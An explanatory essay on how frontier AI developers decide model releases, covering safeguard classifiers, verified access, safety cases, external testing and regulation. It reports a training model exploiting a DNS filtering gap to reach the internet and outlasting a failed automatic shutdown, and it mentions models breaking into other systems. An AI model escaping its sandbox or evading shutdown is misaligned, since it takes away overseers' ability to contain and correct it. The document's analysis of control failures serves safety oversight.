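Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Dangerous and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore also blocked a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but resemble risky ones. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have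 delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about symptoms or lab results, students could use the model to revise for exams, and clinicians got more help. But Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

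Benchmarks provide another estimate of the cost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks include computational biology and other scientific computing, the September card reports:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so the safeguards are the obvious explanation for the gap of 5.1 points. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 leads it by only 3.5, so on this test the public loses about 60% of the improvement to the safeguards. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so that percentage is very uncertain and chance could account for some of the gap. However, the June models differed in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

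The loss is probably much smaller on ordinary work. *Behold Mythos!*, also on DeepLearning.AI, reports that even with the fallback on, Fable 5 ranked first on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

Falling back to another model can also make behaviour slightly worse. When Anthropic ran its automated audit on the complete system, Fable 5.1 regressed slightly on several measures because the model that took over was less well aligned. Developers should therefore test conversations that switch models partway through, since users will have them.

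Anthropic has continued to reduce the number of blocks. Fable 5.1 interrupted defensive coding much less than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. A fall in blocks could mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes or that it is more lenient. To tell which, a reader needs the rates at which it blocks harmless requests and allows harmful ones, measured on the same prompts before and after the change. A developer should also report wrong blocks separately for biologists, security staff and everyone else.

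### Verified access

People can apply for a version of the model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards block their work. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from organisations with beneficial uses in either field. Anthropic can lift one restriction at a time. In June, for example, it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place, since vaccine research does not require writing exploits.

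Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the scheme for security professionals has worked since October. Applicants choose whichever of three access tiers suits their work. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, such as Mythos 5.1, so the tiers differ in what the classifiers block rather than in which models people get. In return, users accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

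Monitoring verified users is necessary because a background check can't predict what a person will do. An honest company may employ a dishonest analyst or lose a password. Verification does make malicious use rarer, though. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is malicious among the public and 1 in 100,000 among verified users, a larger share of the same classifier's flags would be false alarms among verified users, so it makes sense to block fewer of their sessions and have people investigate the most suspicious activity instead.

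A company can also give customers the results of a capability without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for people to review. The customer gets a list of flaws but can't direct the model to attack someone else's network.

OpenAI began with a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to do more security work, companies could request access for whole teams, and OpenAI reserved its most permissive models for researchers it invited. Like Anthropic, it sent some risky-looking requests to an older model. Checking identities lets in far more people than choosing 50 partners does, including volunteers who maintain small software libraries alone. It is also a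 weaker filter, because criminals can pass an identity check too. OpenAI's approach suits moderately dangerous abilities, but a model like Mythos Preview justified a short list of partners, at least for the first few months.

### Who should decide who gets access?

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could search their software with the strongest tool available. A small hospital supplier or a water company in a poor country may need that help as much as a large bank does, but is less likely to know whom to ask. A company that chooses its own partners may also favour its best customers. Anthropic says it expanded access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. This provides some outside scrutiny, but it won't reassure defenders in countries on bad terms with the US.

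The restriction on AI research raises a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic's staff use its strongest models to build the next ones, while outsiders who ask for help with frontier AI development may get a weaker model. Slowing AI research elsewhere may be good for safety, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company should not decide alone how far the restriction goes.

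Defenders of the scheme can reply that giving everyone Mythos Preview in April would have been fair only in a formal sense. A criminal group could have started using it the same day, while the hospital supplier would still have needed staff to read the reports and repair the flaws. Somebody had to go first, and it makes sense to start with widely used software because millions of people benefit when its maker repairs a flaw. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have withheld the whole model, leaving everyone else with Opus instead of Fable.

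Anthropic (2026) later widened the help it offers, announcing in October free, regular security scans for open-source projects that want them and a programme that sends engineers and models to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This partly answers the objection, because a volunteer can now benefit from the strongest models without qualifying for direct access. But Anthropic still decides who gets help and can withdraw it.

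The reply is a better justification for starting with unequal access than for letting one company decide who gets it. A developer could make the decision fairer by publishing its criteria and the number of applicants it accepts and rejects, by country and size of organisation, and by telling each rejected applicant why. Someone outside the company should hear appeals.

The inequality is also temporary, because a developer can restrict only its own model. Less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests. Restricting Mythos gave defenders about half a year, and in October Anthropic wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A developer that restricts a model should estimate how soon an open-weight model will catch up, and help organisations that are unlikely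 to finish their repairs by then.

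## Deciding whether to release, and who checks the decision

Testing a model's abilities and safeguards produces dozens of results that can't be combined into a single score, because treating political parties equally doesn't make up for helping someone build a weapon. Frontier developers therefore judge the results against thresholds. Setting these thresholds in advance is important because once the model is finished and the launch is scheduled, everyone involved has a reason to find the results acceptable.

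### From a threshold to a safety case

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

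Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra but needed stronger safeguards first, so the difficult question became whether those safeguards were good enough.

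A developer can answer that question with a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For a model that is good at hacking, the main claim might be that the public version won't give attackers significant help. That could depend on four further claims: the classifiers block exploit writing, no cheap jailbreak exists, nobody can steal the weights, and staff would notice misuse in time. If the argument needs all four, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, then

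chance that the whole argument holds = 0.95⁴ = 81%

Four convincing steps can therefore make a rather weak argument, whereas safeguards that back each other up strengthen it. Two barriers that each fail one time in 100 will both fail only one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same network setting, and that setting is wrong one time in 200, both will fail at least one time in 200. A reviewer should look for such shared assumptions first.

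OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

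### OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October

Eight days earlier, an assumption in one of OpenAI's safety cases had turned out to be false. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. One such model was training on research questions with a stored copy of the web when, on 20 September, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot.

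TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes what happened next. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. So

time until stopped = 15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes

The assumption about monitoring was correct, but detecting the escape did not end it. OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If this alert was highest-priority, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

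OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September. Five days later it announced a wider halt to training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which lasted until 1 October. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It decided to start a new run rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

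OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's new procedures on 18 November, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With that control, the September escape would have lasted about 19 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone gave the order. Monitoring now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

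A model must also pass a safety review before each move to a wider group of users:

| Stage | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, some of which replay past coding work |
| Staff use, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of alerts from staff use, plus outside tests for the most capable models |
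| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious accounts | – |

The review before staff use is the most valuable addition, because a model can speed up AI research or damage the company's own systems long before customers get it. The review also answers a complaint about AI companies in general from two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Cost may be one reason such safeguards are missing. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

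OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself. The Safety Advisory Group can choose whether to examine the decision at each stage, and outsiders can't see how often a model fails.

### When a result is inconclusive

Thresholds are least useful when a result falls close to them. Anthropic's influence-campaign test was inconclusive, for example, and its pace of AI research may or may not have doubled. A developer in this position can release the model and monitor it, treat the threshold as crossed and add the stronger safeguards, or delay the release until it has a better test.

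An example with invented numbers shows how to choose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing such a model with ordinary safeguards would cause $5 billion of harm. Monitoring would prevent half of the harm. Stronger safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm but cost users $100 million in wrongly blocked work. A two-month delay would cost $400 million, but the developer would learn whether the model had crossed the threshold and add the stronger safeguards only if it had.

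| Choice | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release with monitoring | 0.10 × 5,000 × 0.5 | $250 million |
| Treat the threshold as crossed | 100 + 0.10 × 5,000 × 0.1 | $150 million |
| Delay for a better test | 400 + 0.10 × (100 + 500) | $460 million |

Treating the threshold as crossed is the cheapest choice here, and it remains cheaper than monitoring as long as the chance that the model has crossed it is above 5%. Delay makes more sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor it or add safeguards later. Releasing the weights immediately would have an expected cost of $500 million. Waiting would be better unless withholding a dangerous model would cost more than $1 billion.

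OpenAI chose the second option for Astra. On 7 August it decided that the model might have reached Critical and applied its strictest security rules while testing continued. It confirmed 25 days later that the model had reached Critical. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent that time working with a Critical model under weaker protection.

The calculation also shows why an honest company can make the wrong choice for society, because it pays for a delay while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the company would bear only $500 million of the $5 billion. Releasing with monitoring would then cost it $25 million, and the stronger safeguards would cost $105 million if it lost as much from wrong blocks as its users did. It would choose to release with monitoring even if it had read every test correctly.

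Delay can also harm people outside the company, for example if a hospital has to wait for a tool that would find flaws in its software. A developer that delays should explain what it expects to learn and when. Otherwise the delay can continue without making anyone safer.

### Three frameworks and what they leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use thresholds but put them in different places. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

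| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon; a higher threshold for novel weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon; Critical: helps an expert make a dangerous new one | Gives attackers with limited resources enough help to cause severe harm |
| AI research | Progress at twice the earlier pace | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress well above historical rates |
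| Manipulation | Two tiers, in a separate compliance document | No tiers | Systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour that lead to severe harm |
| Jobs, loneliness, unfair treatment, environment, concentration of power | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds for weapons are close enough to compare, but their thresholds for AI research are far apart. A company that doubled its pace of AI research would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a model is "below the threshold" unless they know which threshold was used.

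OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is understandable, since one company's caution achieves less when a similarly dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But if several companies had the same clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

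The last row of the table covers most of what people mean by effects on society. Some of these effects don't suit a threshold because no test before release can predict them well, but a developer could set thresholds for others. For example, it could promise not to release a model that lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by more than one percentage point because of a career break, or one that agrees with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor did. Both effects are easier to measure than the pace of AI research. Since 2025 OpenAI has said that behavioural problems can block a launch, but a published limit would make it easier to see whether the company kept its word.

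### What outside testers get to see

An outside test is a useful check only if the testers have enough access and time. Suppose a team would need 200 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak, and is equally likely to find it in any hour. Then

chance of finding it in t hours = 1 − e^(−t/200)

In 74 hours, roughly the time Trajectory Labs had with Fable 5.1, the team would find it only 31% of the time. Five people working full time for a month, or 800 hours in total, would find it 98% of the time.

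Testers' access varies just as much. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, and UK AISI has tested models with their cyber classifiers switched off, while other testers get only the product with its safeguards on. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, each published an independent report. Such investigations can be very thorough, but they happen after the damage has occurred.

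Readers often can't even confirm which version of a model the testers had. The Future of Life Institute found this problem in the biological and chemical tests of half the flagship models it compared. System cards should state which version was tested, who paid the outside testers, and whether the developer could edit their report.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also want to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. It could produce common tests much faster than a legislature could, but its founders would be setting standards for their own products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

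### What the law requires

No general law in the EU or the United States makes a developer get a licence before it releases a frontier model. The existing rules mostly require documents, and most deal with severe security risks:

| Measure | Dates | Is it binding? | Effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The Act is; signing the code is optional | Severe risks, including manipulation; the Act's definition also covers wider effects on society |
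| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Catastrophic risks only |
| US executive order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026, testing framework finalised by early August | No | Hacking only |
| US request to test before the UK | September 2026 | No | None; it concerns the order of testing |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Yes | Two named models, with no general standard for societal effects |

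The EU has the broadest rules. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which could cover dependence on chatbots or unfair hiring, but in practice companies concentrate on the four risks that the code specifies. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

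In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how it complies with the EU and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. A model that only staff use may therefore receive less scrutiny under this framework, even though it may be the company's strongest.

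According to the news site TensorFeed, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before each release, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so putting 40,000 people out of work or changing the result of an election would not normally qualify.

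The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some power to check what they report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach because companies hold much of the expertise and lawmakers don't yet know which rules would work. But the report concludes that California needs better independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents, without which the state would have to rely mostly on companies' own accounts.

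The federal order covers only hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its deadline, a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. Under the order, agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them.

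The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A company's self-assessment has much the same weakness, because nobody independent can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres do the technical assessment, since they have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, while the government keeps the final decision. There are no published criteria for trusted partners yet, and the paper calls for these too. These are good proposals, although an extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days.

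Governments may also compete over who tests first. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI has often tested models before release, but the experiments it published on Opus 5.5 came out in October, after the public already had the model. If only one government can test before launch, the others have to rely on its judgement, and the US framework doesn't cover elections, jobs or users' wellbeing.

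A government can also quickly withdraw a hosted model after release. In June 2026, a government directive temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their launch. However, a sudden suspension cuts off everyone who depends on the model, including defenders in the middle of repairing their software, so it is a poor substitute for testing before launch.

### Self-assessment or a licence?

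Under self-assessment, the company that hopes to sell the model sets the threshold, chooses the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release. A drug company can't approve its own drug. A licence would require the developer to convince someone who doesn't profit from the launch. Rivals would also have to wait for a licence, so a careful company would lose less business by testing for another month.

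Opponents of licensing have good arguments too. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and may be slow. Anthropic released new versions of its strongest models in June, September and November 2026. If each licence took six months, the public would fall about two versions behind the company's own staff. Large companies could also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, and a government could use licences to reward its friends. This last worry seems reasonable, given the classified benchmark and the missing criteria for trusted partners.

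A narrow licence would avoid much of this. Governments could require one only for models that cross a published threshold for severe harm, such as Astra's for hacking, and set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the decision. Rejected developers could appeal to an independent body. The deadline might have to be longer for open weights, because nobody can reverse their release. Requiring published tests and access for outside researchers makes more sense for unfair hiring or emotional dependence, since evidence about those effects builds up slowly and the developer can usually correct a hosted model.

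The United States is unlikely to introduce such a licence soon. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model.

### What to watch after release

A release decision depends on forecasts, such as how many job applications employers will rank with the model, so the developer should compare those forecasts with what happens after release. For misuse and accidents, it also needs to decide in advance how large an increase would require action. Suppose staff confirm an average of 20 serious cases a week. Chance alone would produce 34 or more in a week only about once in seven years, so 34 is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rate doubled to 40, most weeks would set off the alarm. The developer should adjust the level as the number of users grows, and look separately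 at small groups such as teenagers, whose problems could go unnoticed in the total.

Automatic checks on single conversations miss people who spread their work across several accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search across accounts for hacking, weapons work, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models. Employees and users can also report incidents under the company's response plan, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But none of these methods would find a job applicant whom a model unfairly ranked last, so someone also has to study employers' hiring decisions.

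Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk, as Blockport notes. Six months is a long time when a rival can release a stronger model in two. A developer should run the relevant tests again when:

- it changes the post-training, the system prompt or the safeguards, even if the product keeps its name
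- it adds memory, web access or a tool that lets the model spend money or change files
- someone publishes a jailbreak or a better way to draw out the model's abilities
- actual use goes well beyond the forecast or spreads to a new group, such as children
- an incident shows behaviour that the original tests missed
- a similar open-weight model appears, since this changes what attackers could do without the developer's model

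A new evaluation should include tests based on the failure that prompted it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and found that the model remembered instructions less reliably as a task went on. Rerunning the short tests from before the launch would probably not have revealed this.

The developer also has to be able to act on a bad result. For a hosted model, it should keep the previous version ready and name someone who can order a switch back to it without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025.
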